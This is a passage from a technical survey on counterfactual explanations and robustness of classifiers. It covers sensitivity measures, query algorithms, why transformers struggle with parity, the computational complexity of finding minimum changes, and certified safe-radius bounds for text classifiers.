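
For the second inequality, suppose x has m sufficient reasons, no two of which overlap. Any change that flips the output must alter at least one position in each of them, so r(x) ≥ m, and a prediction with many such reasons is robust.

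For example, suppose a function on six bits outputs 1 if bits 1 and 2 are both 1, or bits 3 and 4 are, or bits 5 and 6 are, and outputs 0 otherwise. At 111111, any one pair is sufficient for an output of 1, so the smallest change that flips the output is one bit in each pair, or three bits in total. Changing bits {1,3,5} flips the output, and so does changing bits {2,4,6}. These sets are disjoint and use all six bits, so the block sensitivity is 2, which is also the certificate size.

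A decision can have many sufficient reasons and still be easy to reverse if those reasons overlap. The automaton that rejects the alphabet in capital letters has 8,192 sufficient reasons for doing so, but at most two of them are disjoint, and changing two letters reverses the decision. A prediction can also be robust without disjoint reasons. Majority at 11111 has a minimum change of 3, although any two of its sufficient reasons overlap.

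Robustness also limits bs(x), the maximum number of disjoint sets of positions that can each flip the output when changed. Each set has at least r(x) positions, so in a string of length n, bs(x) × r(x) is at most n.

### Finding a nearest counterfactual by asking questions

Sensitivity also affects how hard it is to find a nearest counterfactual for a black-box model, where one can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The obvious method tries all single changes, then all pairs, and so on. With 1,000 binary features, if at least three must change to flip the output, this can take about 167 million queries.

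Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, give a faster method for *monotone* models, in which raising a feature never lowers the output. Majority is monotone and parity is not. The film-review program is monotone if one orders words by their score. Let S be the model's highest sensitivity at any input and d the number of features. With high probability, their algorithm finds every nearest counterfactual of a model with binary features in

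S^O(r(x)) × log d

queries, where O(r(x)) means at most a constant times r(x). The obvious method needs d^O(r(x)).

The algorithm relies on a decision tree that computes the same function as the model. Each internal node looks up one feature, and each leaf gives an output.

1. The input x follows one path from the root to a leaf. A counterfactual at distance 1 must differ from x in a feature on this path, since otherwise it would reach the same leaf.
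2. To find counterfactuals at distance 2, the algorithm flips a feature on the path, follows the new path that results, and flips one of the features on that. It continues in this way for larger distances.
3. The whole tree may be far too large to build, so the algorithm constructs only the paths it needs.

In a tree of depth 20, at most 1,350 other paths take a different branch from x at three or fewer nodes, however many features the model has.

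The method is fast only if the tree is shallow. The algorithm finds a small set of features that can guarantee some output, looks up all of them, and repeats this on the function that remains. Any set that guarantees output 0 shares a feature with any set that guarantees output 1, because otherwise an input could match both. So each round removes at least one feature from every set that guarantees the opposite output. After at most 2S rounds, the output no longer depends on the remaining features.

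Monotonicity matters for two reasons. First, it lets the algorithm recognize a leaf with two queries, because a monotone function is constant if it gives the same output when all free features are 0 as when they are all 1. A function that outputs 1 only for one combination, such as 0110, would pass this test without being constant. Second, the largest certificate size of a monotone function equals its largest sensitivity, as Noam Nisan proved in 1989, so low sensitivity ensures that small certificates exist.

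Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Suppose the input is all 0s and the output depends on only S features. The model outputs 1 if more than k of these features are 1, or if exactly the k features in a secret set are 1. The secret set gives the only counterfactual at distance k, and each query can test at most one possible set. With S = 20 and k = 3, there are 1,140 possible sets. In general, the number of queries must grow as S to a power proportional to k, as long as k is not too close to S.

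The log d term is necessary too. If the output copies one unknown feature out of 1,000, identifying that feature requires ten yes/no answers. Ten are also enough, because each query can set half of the remaining candidates to 1 and so halve the list. A local search, which changes one feature at a time from an earlier query, needs a number of queries proportional to d even in this case.

The saving is large only if few features matter for any one input. Majority on d bits has a sensitivity of about d/2, so the bound is hardly better than trying everything. Most text classifiers are not monotone, since adding a word such as "not" can push the output either way.

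### The sensitivity of language tasks

Counting flips makes less sense for text, because most word replacements produce nonsense. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) therefore considers only plausible changes. For a set of positions P, it keeps the rest of the text fixed, draws likely replacements for P, and measures the variance of the output on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance is 0 if the output never changes and 1 if it splits evenly between the two extremes. The paper's version of block sensitivity is the largest possible sum of these variances over all ways of dividing the text into non-overlapping sets.

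The calculation used XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, to generate ten replacements for each set of tokens, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on most of the tasks, to label the results. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the calculation covered only runs of up to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of larger segments, which gives a lower bound. On 20 short film reviews, where checking every set was also feasible, this restriction lowered the average from 1.59 to 1.35 but barely changed the ranking of the reviews.

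In tests on 15 tasks, block sensitivity was mostly below 3 for simple text classification, such as judging whether a review is positive. It was highest for three tasks that require reasoning: deciding whether one text implies another, recognizing paraphrases, and working out what a pronoun refers to. In one example of implication, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies that Jobs worked for Apple. The method found five separate places where a change could remove the implication, such as by replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the conclusion.

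Reviews that mixed positive and negative words had higher sensitivity. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93, while "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88. The second review has three separate places where a plausible change makes it negative.

Sensitivity also predicted which tasks are hard for simple models. Across tasks, it had a correlation of −0.71 with how much a model that averages word vectors improved on guessing the most common label. The correlation was −0.82 for a recurrent network without pretraining, and RoBERTa showed none. Hahn and colleagues prove that, for models that average word vectors, maximum block sensitivity does not grow with the length of the text.

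High scores could have come from RoBERTa's errors on strange sentences, so people labeled the altered texts. Scores from human labels correlated with the original scores at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for implication. In a second experiment, 30 people looked for separate places where an edit would flip a text's label, and they found more for implication than for reviews.

This sensitivity differs from vulnerability to adversarial examples, where the model's output changes but the correct label does not. A low score does not rule out a close counterfactual. In the "gorgeous" review, all ten replacements for one adjective were positive or neutral words such as "stylish" and "shocking", so that position scored 0. A replacement to which XLNet assigns low probability might still flip the label.

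### Why transformers struggle with parity

Transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared them with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Both were trained on 1,000 randomly labeled 40-bit strings until they made no errors on the training data. The transformers learned functions with much lower average sensitivity (the mean of s(x) over all strings).

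This bias helped transformers learn functions that depend on only a few bits. They learned these almost perfectly even with 10% label noise, while LSTMs fitted the noise. However, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the same bias can prevent transformers from learning the correct function when the noise is in the input bits.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the bias mathematically. Researchers already knew that some transformers compute parity, because others had built one by hand. The difficulty lies in finding such a network by training. The argument has four steps:

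1. A transformer combines information from different positions through *attention*, which takes weighted averages. The weights sum to 1, so in a string of n symbols a typical symbol has a weight of about 1/n, and flipping it barely moves the average.
2. Parity requires every flip to reverse the output, so the network must greatly amplify these small differences.
3. It can do so through *layer normalization*, a step that divides a list of numbers by their spread. If the numbers are nearly equal, the spread is tiny and the division magnifies any difference.
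4. The numbers are only this close for finely tuned parameters. A small random change to the parameters usually increases the spread, and the amplification disappears.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on *sharpness*, the average squared change in output after a small random change to the parameters. For a transformer that is much wider than it is deep and outputs −1 or 1, the sharpness on very long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks quickly with width. The bound holds however small the parameter change is.

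| Function | Average sensitivity | Divided by n, for long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 1 |
| Majority | proportional to √n | approaches 0 |
| First (copies the first bit) | 1 | approaches 0 |

Even a tiny error in the parameters therefore makes a network compute parity incorrectly on long enough strings. This also explains why networks trained on short strings fail on longer ones.

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other functions. In 39 successful runs on parity with 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero.

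They also trained transformers on some of the input-output pairs of random functions of 10 bits, then used them to label all 1,024 strings. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, especially with little training data.

Parity becomes easy if a transformer outputs intermediate results. A two-state automaton computes parity by updating a running answer after each bit. A transformer that outputs this running answer at every step needs only the previous answer and one new bit, so each step has low sensitivity. With this method, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

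The theorem applies to very long inputs and does not give the length at which the difficulty starts. It covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models let each position see only earlier ones. It also describes the parameter settings that compute a function, not the training process.

### How much of parameter space computes a function

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at the whole distribution of sensitivity across strings instead of the average. They choose the parameters of a transformer at random and ask how many strings have sensitivity 0, so that no single flip changes the output. For a network with L layers of width D, they prove that with probability 1 there are at least

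N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings of length N, once N is large enough. The reason is similar to that of Hahn and Rofin. For any given string, random parameters seldom produce the tiny spread that strong amplification requires.

A function with no strings of sensitivity 0 therefore occupies a region of parameter space with zero volume. This applies to both parity and the function that copies the first bit, since flipping the first bit always changes the copied output. The earlier theorem does not cover the copying function because its average sensitivity is only 1. Majority has exponentially many strings with sensitivity 0, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it occupies a region with positive volume.

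A Boolean function chosen uniformly at random has at least one string of sensitivity 0 with a probability of only about 0.63 for large N, which suggests that the result does not merely reflect how common such strings are in Boolean functions generally.

In experiments with 100-bit strings, randomly initialized transformers had a sensitivity at or near 0 on most strings. After training, the networks computed majority and the first bit perfectly but failed on parity. The success on the first bit does not contradict the theorem, because "large enough" can be very large. For a 6-layer network of width 512, the formula gives more strings than exist at every length from 2 to about 310, so the guarantee cannot apply at those lengths.

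### What low average sensitivity means for one prediction

A bias towards low average sensitivity does not guarantee a large minimum change at a given input. Average sensitivity only limits the share of strings that can have a counterfactual one flip away, because each string with r(x) = 1 adds at least 1 to the total sensitivity. If the average is 0.1, at most 10% of strings can have such a counterfactual. If the average is 1 or more, this bound allows every string to have one.

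A function can have a tiny average sensitivity and still make a fragile prediction. Suppose a function outputs 1 only if all 20 bits are 1. Its average sensitivity is about 0.00004, but flipping any bit of the one string it accepts changes the output to 0. Any explanation of an acceptance will be for this string.

Majority on 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8. Roughly 16% of strings are one flip from a counterfactual, and each of these has 51 nearest counterfactuals. The other 84% have a sensitivity of 0, and the string of all 1s is 51 flips from its nearest counterfactual. The average is therefore not enough to determine whether a single flip can change the output for a given input, or how many flips are needed if it can't.

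An input can have a small minimum change and still have a good counterfactual explanation. When the output copies the first bit, r(x) = 1 for every string, as with parity. But each string has only one nearest counterfactual, which flips the bit that determines the output.

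## From nearest neighbours to transformers: how hard the minimum change is to compute

For a finite automaton, the time needed to compute the minimum change grows in proportion to the length of the input. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for neural networks, and there is strong evidence from complexity theory that none exists. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time to solve them grows with the size of their input, which here includes the model's description as well as x and k.

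A yes/no problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the time stays below a fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. The question "is r(x) ≤ k?" is in NP for any model that runs in polynomial time on discrete inputs, because a counterfactual within distance k is a proof that a program can check by running the model on it and measuring the distance. An *NP-complete* problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP.

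The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have proofs of this kind. The answer to "is the prediction robust at distance k?" is "no" exactly when the answer to "is r(x) ≤ k?" is "yes", so a counterfactual within distance k proves that the prediction is not robust. Verifying robustness is therefore coNP-complete whenever the minimum-change question is NP-complete. In those cases, there is no known way to give a proof of this kind for every robust prediction.

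### Models with a fast exact method

Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model with binary features. The simplest is the *perceptron*, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the constant is 6, and the input is (1,0,1). The total is 3 − 2 + 6 = 7, so the output is 1. Each possible change has a fixed effect on the total:

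- Changing feature 1 from 1 to 0 lowers it by 3.
- Changing feature 2 from 0 to 1 lowers it by 5.
- Changing feature 3 from 1 to 0 raises it by 2.

The algorithm makes the most effective change first. Changing feature 2 lowers the total to 2, which leaves the output at 1. Changing feature 1 as well lowers the total to −1 and flips the output, so r(x) = 2. This greedy method is exact because the effect of one change does not depend on the others, so if the k most effective changes don't flip the output, no other k changes will.

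A *free binary decision diagram* generalizes a decision tree by allowing branches to merge, but no path tests the same feature twice. The algorithm works upwards from the leaves. A leaf with the opposite output has distance 0 and a leaf with the current output has infinite distance. The distance of any other node is the smaller of two numbers: the distance of the branch that x follows, and the distance of the other branch plus 1.

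For example, a diagram for the function that outputs 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3 is true can test x3 first, then x1, then x2. With the input (0,0,0), reaching a leaf with output 1 from the x2 node takes one change, to x2. From the x1 node it takes two, because both x1 and x2 have to change. From the x3 node it takes two changes if x3 stays the same and one if x3 changes, so r(x) = 1. The automaton algorithm uses the same idea, with states in place of nodes.

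An easy minimum change does not imply that other explanations are easy. Barceló and colleagues also determined the difficulty of finding a sufficient reason with as few features as possible:

| Model | Minimum change | Fewest features in a sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial | polynomial |
| Free binary decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Multilayer network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

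Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than NP. Even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete for a network. The middle row also applies to ordinary decision trees, which many people consider easy to interpret.

### Why networks are hard

The networks in the table are *ReLU networks*, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and replaces negative results with 0. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, the unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". "Or" can be built from these two. A network can therefore compute any logical formula, with a size at most polynomial in the size of the formula.

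The proof of hardness turns a puzzle about graphs into a network. Suppose four junctions a, b, c and d lie in a row, with a corridor between each junction and the next. A building manager wants a camera at one end or the other of every corridor. The network has one input per junction, which is 1 if there is a camera, and computes

(a or b) and (b or c) and (c or d)

With no cameras, the input is 0000 and the output is 0. A counterfactual is a placement that covers every corridor, and its Hamming distance from 0000 is the number of cameras. The minimum change is 2, for example with cameras at b and c. The same construction works for any layout, so a fast method for finding the minimum change in any network would also find the fewest cameras for any layout. This problem, called *vertex cover*, is NP-complete.

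The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that a trained network is as hard to verify as one built from a puzzle. However, exact verification has also been slow on trained networks that recognize handwritten digits.

When at most k of n features may change, trying every set of k changes takes about nᵏ steps, which quickly becomes impractical. Vertex cover can be solved much faster when k is small, in about 2ᵏ steps times the size of the graph. Barceló and colleagues give evidence that no similar method exists for neural networks. Even for networks with six layers and weights of limited precision, the problem is at least as hard as others for which researchers expect the exponent of n to grow with k. Under a further assumption about the complexity classes involved, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

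Combining simple models can also make the problem hard. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that the minimum-change problem is NP-complete for ensembles of decision trees and for ensembles of linear models such as perceptrons, even with only two linear models. Suppose one model outputs 1 if a weighted sum is at least 100, the other outputs 1 if the same sum is at most 100, and the ensemble outputs 1 only if both do. A counterfactual to an output of 0 must make the sum exactly 100, and deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-complete.

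The problem is still manageable when there are few trees. An algorithm can go through every way of choosing one leaf from each tree, discard the combinations whose leaves contradict each other or that give the original output, and count the changes each remaining combination requires. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations. If the number of trees can grow, the problem stays NP-complete even when each tree has constant size.

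### Nearest neighbors and the shape of the boundary

A *k-nearest-neighbor* classifier stores labeled examples and gives each new input the majority label of the k closest examples. (This k is unrelated to the edit budget.) Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) show in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that how hard the minimum change is to compute depends on the distance measure and on whether the inputs are binary or real-valued.

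Under l2 distance, the points equally far from two examples form a flat surface, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. So with k = 1, each example of the opposite class has a flat-sided region of inputs that are at least as close to it as to any example of the current class. Finding the point in that region nearest the original input is a convex quadratic programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. The algorithm does this for every example of the opposite class and keeps the closest result.

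For larger k, each choice of the examples that decide the vote has its own region. With 500 examples in each class, there are 500 regions for k = 1, about 62 million for k = 3 and about 2.6 trillion for k = 5. The running time is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k, and the paper gives evidence that this growth is unavoidable. If k is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete.

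Under l1 distance, the boundary bends. For examples at (0,0) and (4,2), the points equally far from both form a vertical line up to (3,0), a diagonal to (1,2), then another vertical line upwards. The bends occur because each coordinate of a point can lie below both examples, between them or above them. With n features, there are up to 3ⁿ combinations of these cases.

Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete under l1 distance, even with k = 1 and one example per class. Their construction makes each feature almost all-or-nothing. For example, let A = (3, 4, 5) be the class 1 example and B = (2.75, 3.625, 4.5) the class 0 example. The input (0, 0, 0) is 12 from A and 10.875 from B, so it is in class 0. A counterfactual has to close this gap of 1.125.

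| Feature | Raised from 0 to | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

Raising feature 1 from 0 to 2.75 closes none of the gap, because it brings the point closer to both examples by the same amount. Only the last 0.25 narrows the gap, because it brings the point closer to A and farther from B. No single feature closes the whole gap. The smallest change that does is to raise features 1 and 2, and its size is 6.9375 because the last step can stop slightly early. With many features, choosing which ones to raise is a version of the knapsack problem, an NP-complete problem in which one must pack enough value into a bag that holds a limited weight.

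Under l2, the minimum change is easy to compute for the same two examples. The nearest boundary point is the input's perpendicular projection onto the boundary, at about (2.50, 3.74, 4.99), and a formula gives its distance from the input as about 6.72.

Binary inputs are hard for a different reason. The boundary between two binary examples is flat under Hamming distance, so with k = 1 and one example in each class, the classifier is just a perceptron. With many examples, a counterfactual must satisfy many conditions at once, because it must be closer to one example of the opposite class than to every example of the current class. A binary counterfactual must also lie at a corner of a cube, and rounding the best real-valued point to a corner may violate some of these conditions. Barceló and colleagues prove that the binary case is NP-complete for every fixed odd k, again by reduction from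 vertex cover.

Exact answers are still possible in practice despite these results. The same paper uses general-purpose solvers for k = 1 and finds explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. In one case, the nearest counterfactual changed the classification of a handwritten 4 to a 9 by flipping 13 of the image's 784 black-or-white pixels.

### When the type of input matters

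Real-valued inputs make the problem easier for nearest neighbors under l2 but can make it harder for other models. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that score each feature separately and add up the scores. The film-review program is an example, since it scores every word independently. Some additive models use a small neural network or an ensemble of trees to compute each score.

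The greedy method for perceptrons also works here if an algorithm can find the most effective change to each feature. If each feature has a short list of possible values, the algorithm can try them all and find the minimum change in polynomial time, however complicated the scores are. If a feature can be any real number and its score comes from a neural network, finding the lowest score may be hard even with one input, because a single number can encode a long string of bits. Finding the minimum change is then NP-complete. It still takes polynomial time if the scores are *splines*, smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces, because calculus gives their lowest points.

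| Classifier | Binary inputs | Real-valued inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors with fixed k | NP-complete | polynomial under l2, NP-complete under l1 |
| Additive model with neural networks as parts | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For the last three rows, the distance is the number of features that change. Nearest-neighbor classifiers are sensitive to input type, as additive models are, but in the opposite direction. Bassan and colleagues describe this sensitivity as unique to additive models, but they compare additive models only with trees, tree ensembles and neural networks.

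Grouping each feature's values into a few bins therefore makes the minimum change tractable to compute for any additive model. The result is exact for the binned inputs but may miss a smaller change within a bin.

### Whether an approximate answer is easier

If the exact minimum is too hard to compute, a counterfactual at most twice as far away might still be useful. Artelt and colleagues survey the known complexity results and add new ones about approximation. They report that the minimum change can be computed in polynomial time for perceptrons, decision trees and free binary decision diagrams, but is hard to compute for ReLU networks, graph neural networks and most ensembles.

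It also lists monotone classifiers as polynomial, but finding their smallest change cannot take polynomial time unless P = NP. The camera formula is monotone, since adding a camera never uncovers a corridor, and its minimum-change problem is NP-complete. One can quickly find a contrastive explanation for a monotone classifier, but not necessarily the smallest one.

The new theorems concern Wachter and colleagues' objective, which is the size of the change plus a penalty for missing the desired output. Assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for averages of decision trees and for nearest-neighbor models, all with binary inputs and a squared-error penalty.

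The proof builds a model from a logical formula. The model outputs 0 if the input satisfies the formula and a huge number otherwise, and the desired output is 0. Suppose there are 100 features and the huge number is a million. The total to be minimised is the number of changed features plus the square of the output's error. An input that satisfies the formula has a total of at most 100, and any other input has a total of at least 10¹². An algorithm that guaranteed a total within a factor of a billion of the minimum would have to find a satisfying input whenever there was one, which is an NP-complete task. The huge number can grow exponentially with the size of the model because writing it down takes few digits.

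The exponential factor comes from the penalty, because distance alone can't produce it. With 100 binary features, every counterfactual is between 1 and 100 changes away, so any valid one is within a factor of 100 of the minimum. In this construction, it is hard to find a valid counterfactual at all. No fast algorithm can approximate r(x) within any finite factor for every network, since it would have to determine whether r(x) is finite, and therefore whether a counterfactual exists. This obstacle disappears if a valid counterfactual is already known, such as an example from the other class.

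*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the size of the minimum l1 change to a ReLU network's input within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For a million neurons, ln n is about 14. The bound describes how the error grows for large networks, so 14 is only a rough guide for any particular network.

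The theorems of Artelt and colleagues do not cover real-valued inputs, so it remains unclear how close popular gradient-based searches come to the best solution. The construction for nearest neighbours uses as many neighbours as the formula has clauses, so it does not apply to a classifier with k = 1. Like the other hardness results, the theorems concern the worst case. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for reasonably good counterfactuals instead of the closest ones and studying how methods perform on average. Reasonably good counterfactuals may be enough to advise a loan applicant, but they cannot establish robustness.

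### Recurrent networks and transformers on inputs of fixed length

The survey's table has no row for recurrent networks or transformers, but the results for ReLU networks largely determine how hard the problem is for these models when the input has a fixed length and a finite alphabet. The problem is in NP, since one can check a proposed counterfactual by running the model on it. To show that it is NP-complete, one only needs to build a recurrent network and a transformer that each compute the camera formula.

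- A recurrent network can store each bit in a separate part of its state as it reads the input. Its output layers, if they form a ReLU network, can then compute the formula.
- A transformer can use one attention layer to collect all the bits at a single position, with position information to keep them apart. Its feed-forward layers, which are ReLU networks in many designs, can then compute the formula.

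Both constructions take polynomial time, so computing the minimum change is NP-complete for both types of model. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use similar reasoning in *Unifying Formal Explanations* to state their results for every architecture at least as expressive as a ReLU network.

The automaton algorithm applies to recurrent networks in principle, but the automaton can be too large for it to be practical. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network whose state consists of D numbers with b bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(bD) states. A network state of 100 numbers with 8 bits each gives an automaton with 2⁸⁰⁰ states, far too many for the algorithm to go through.

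### Inputs of any length

If insertions can make the input arbitrarily long, a more basic question is whether any counterfactual exists. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a given transformer accepts at least one word. If the transformer rejects a word x, then r(x) is finite under Levenshtein distance exactly when the transformer accepts some other word, because insertions, deletions and substitutions can turn any word into any other.

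They prove that the question is undecidable for *encoders*, transformers that read a whole input and classify it, if the numbers inside them can be arbitrarily precise. In the proof, an encoder accepts a word only if the word describes a correct solution to a tiling puzzle, and no algorithm can tell for every such puzzle whether it has a solution. The encoders need only attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, small ReLU networks, and position information that includes running sums. The question stays undecidable even if the number of bits of precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

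Two restrictions make the question decidable. One is a limit on the length of the word. With this limit, the question is NP-complete if the size of the problem is measured by the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured by the number of digits in the limit. NEXPTIME is the class in which the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long. For example, a limit of a million symbols takes only seven digits to write, but writing out one word of that length takes a million steps.

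The other restriction is to store every value in the encoder in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. Sälzer and colleagues show that the question is then decidable at any input length, but at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME if the encoder can use arbitrary position information.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a still higher bound for transformers in which each attention step selects exactly one position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any word is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with exponential memory. Unlike the NP-completeness results, this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming P ≠ NP.

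The reason is that a small transformer can check a very long count. One example uses words that list every four-bit number in order, from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a separator after each number. A rule also limits which letters can be neighbors. Every accepted word has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. If the input is the single letter "a", the nearest counterfactual is 95 insertions away.

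More elaborate versions count so far that, for some transformers of size polynomial in N, the shortest accepted word has length at least 2^(2^(cN)), for some constant c. If cN is 10, this bound has 309 digits. For a short rejected input, r(x) is then finite but so large that nobody could write down the counterfactual or use it as an explanation.

### A fixed number of edits

Whether a counterfactual exists within k edits is decidable, even for encoders where the question is undecidable without that limit. Each edit adds at most one symbol, so an input of length n can grow to at most n + k symbols. As with recurrent networks, a finite alphabet then leaves only finitely many words to test.

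With a large vocabulary, the number of inputs within k edits grows quickly as k increases. An input of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be changed in about a million ways by replacing one token and about 475 billion ways by replacing two. Allowing insertions and deletions roughly doubles the number of inputs within one edit. For any fixed k, the number of inputs within k edits grows only polynomially with the length of the original input, but the exponent increases with k. If k is instead given as part of the problem and is no larger than the input's length, the problem is NP-complete.

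Trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on without a limit finds a nearest counterfactual if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, though each completed round proves that the prediction is robust at a larger distance. With real-valued inputs, even the first round has infinitely many inputs to check, so an algorithm has to reason about whole regions at once.

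## Text classifiers on word embeddings: bounding the minimum change from both sides

Neural text classifiers first look up each word in an *embedding*, a table that gives every word a list of numbers. The lists all have the same length, so each word is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and replacing a word means moving from one point to another. A verifier can therefore treat the text as a real-valued input and analyze a whole region of points at once, instead of testing substitutions one by one.

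### The maximal safe radius

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, apply the minimum change to this space. They choose the positions I that may change, keep the other words fixed, and define the *maximal safe radius* as the distance from the text to the nearest point where the class changes:

MSR(x, I) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x), and x′ differs from x only at positions in I }

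This is r(x), written as an infimum, with a distance between vectors and restricted to certain positions.

The embedding is rescaled so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible l2 distance between two words, the *diameter*, is then the square root of the number of dimensions, which is about 2.2 for five dimensions and 10 for a hundred. If the radius for one position is larger than the diameter, no replacement for that word can change the class. If this holds at every position, the minimum change in Hamming distance is at least 2.

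The meaning of a small distance depends on the embedding. GloVe builds its vectors from how often words occur together, so "good" and "bad" can be close, since both fit "the movie was ...". An embedding trained with a sentiment classifier tends to put "good" near "nice" and far from "bad".

Computing the radius exactly is NP-hard, so La Malfa and colleagues bound it from both sides.

### The upper bound: searching for a replacement

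For the upper bound, La Malfa and colleagues look for replacements that change the class with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play board games. The first level of the tree has one node for each word in the text, the second level has pairs of words, and so on. The search repeats four steps:

1. It selects a node that has lowered the classifier's confidence a lot or that it has rarely visited.
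2. It expands the node by adding one more word to the set of words to replace.
3. It draws 1,000 random replacements from the nearest words in the embedding, records any that change the class, and notes the largest drop in confidence.
4. It passes this result back up the tree to guide the next selection.

A filter then removes replacements with an unsuitable part of speech, such as a verb in place of a noun. If the search finds nothing, the prediction may still be fragile, because the search covers only part of the vocabulary and stops after a limited time.

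### The lower bound: linear relaxation

*Linear relaxation* gives the lower bound by enclosing each curved or bent function in the network between straight lines. A verifier can then combine these lines layer by layer and calculate their lowest value over a region around the text.

For example, suppose a classifier reads a single number x, which is 0 for the original word, and has one ReLU unit:

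z = 1 + 2x,  h = max(0, z),  score = h − x − 0.25

The class is positive if the score is above 0. At x = 0 the score is 0.75. To prove that the class stays positive for every x from −1 to 1, the verifier takes three steps:

1. It finds the range of z, which is −1 to 3. The unit can therefore be either on or off.
2. It encloses h between two lines. The upper one joins the ends of the range, so h ≤ 0.75z + 0.75. The lower one is h ≥ αz, which holds for any slope α from 0 to 1.
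3. It substitutes the lower line into the score. With α = 0.5, h ≥ 0.5 + x, so the score is at least 0.5 + x − x − 0.25 = 0.25. This is positive, so the radius is at least 1.

The upper line is unnecessary here, but it matters when a later layer subtracts h. The choice of slope can decide whether the proof succeeds:

| Slope α | Lower bound on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.25 | not certified |
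| 0.5 | 0.25 | certified |
| 1 | −0.25 | not certified |

The true minimum is 0.25, at x = −0.5, so the two failures are false alarms. A common rule is to use whichever slope, 0 or 1, gives the smaller area between the two lines. Here the area is 6 for slope 0 and 2 for slope 1, so the rule gives slope 1 and the proof fails.

La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing tools that work this way. CNN-Cert handles convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters along the text. POPQORN handles recurrent networks, including LSTMs. An LSTM also multiplies pairs of quantities that vary with the input when it updates its memory, so POPQORN bounds each product above and below with planes. For both tools, the certified radius is the largest distance at which the proof succeeds.

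### What the two bounds found

La Malfa and colleagues trained more than 20 networks on four datasets. They used GloVe, a version of GloVe built from Twitter posts, and an embedding trained for each task with the Keras library. The embeddings had between 5 and 100 dimensions. The table gives results for replacing a single word, for networks using 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, averaged over 100 texts per dataset. Both bounds are fractions of the diameter.

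| Dataset | Classes | Average length in words | Longest input used | Lower bound | Upper bound | Search success per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS (news topics) | 7 | 17 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.679 | 96.5% |
| SST (film reviews) | 2 | 17 | 25 | 0.007 | 0.646 | 81.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 37 | 49 | 0.005 | 0.898 | 22.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 231 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.951 | 39.7% |

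The upper bounds are between about 50 and 700 times the lower bounds. Part of this gap is artificial because La Malfa and colleagues entered the full diameter as a word's upper bound when the search found no successful replacement. The averages therefore include these placeholders as well as measured distances.

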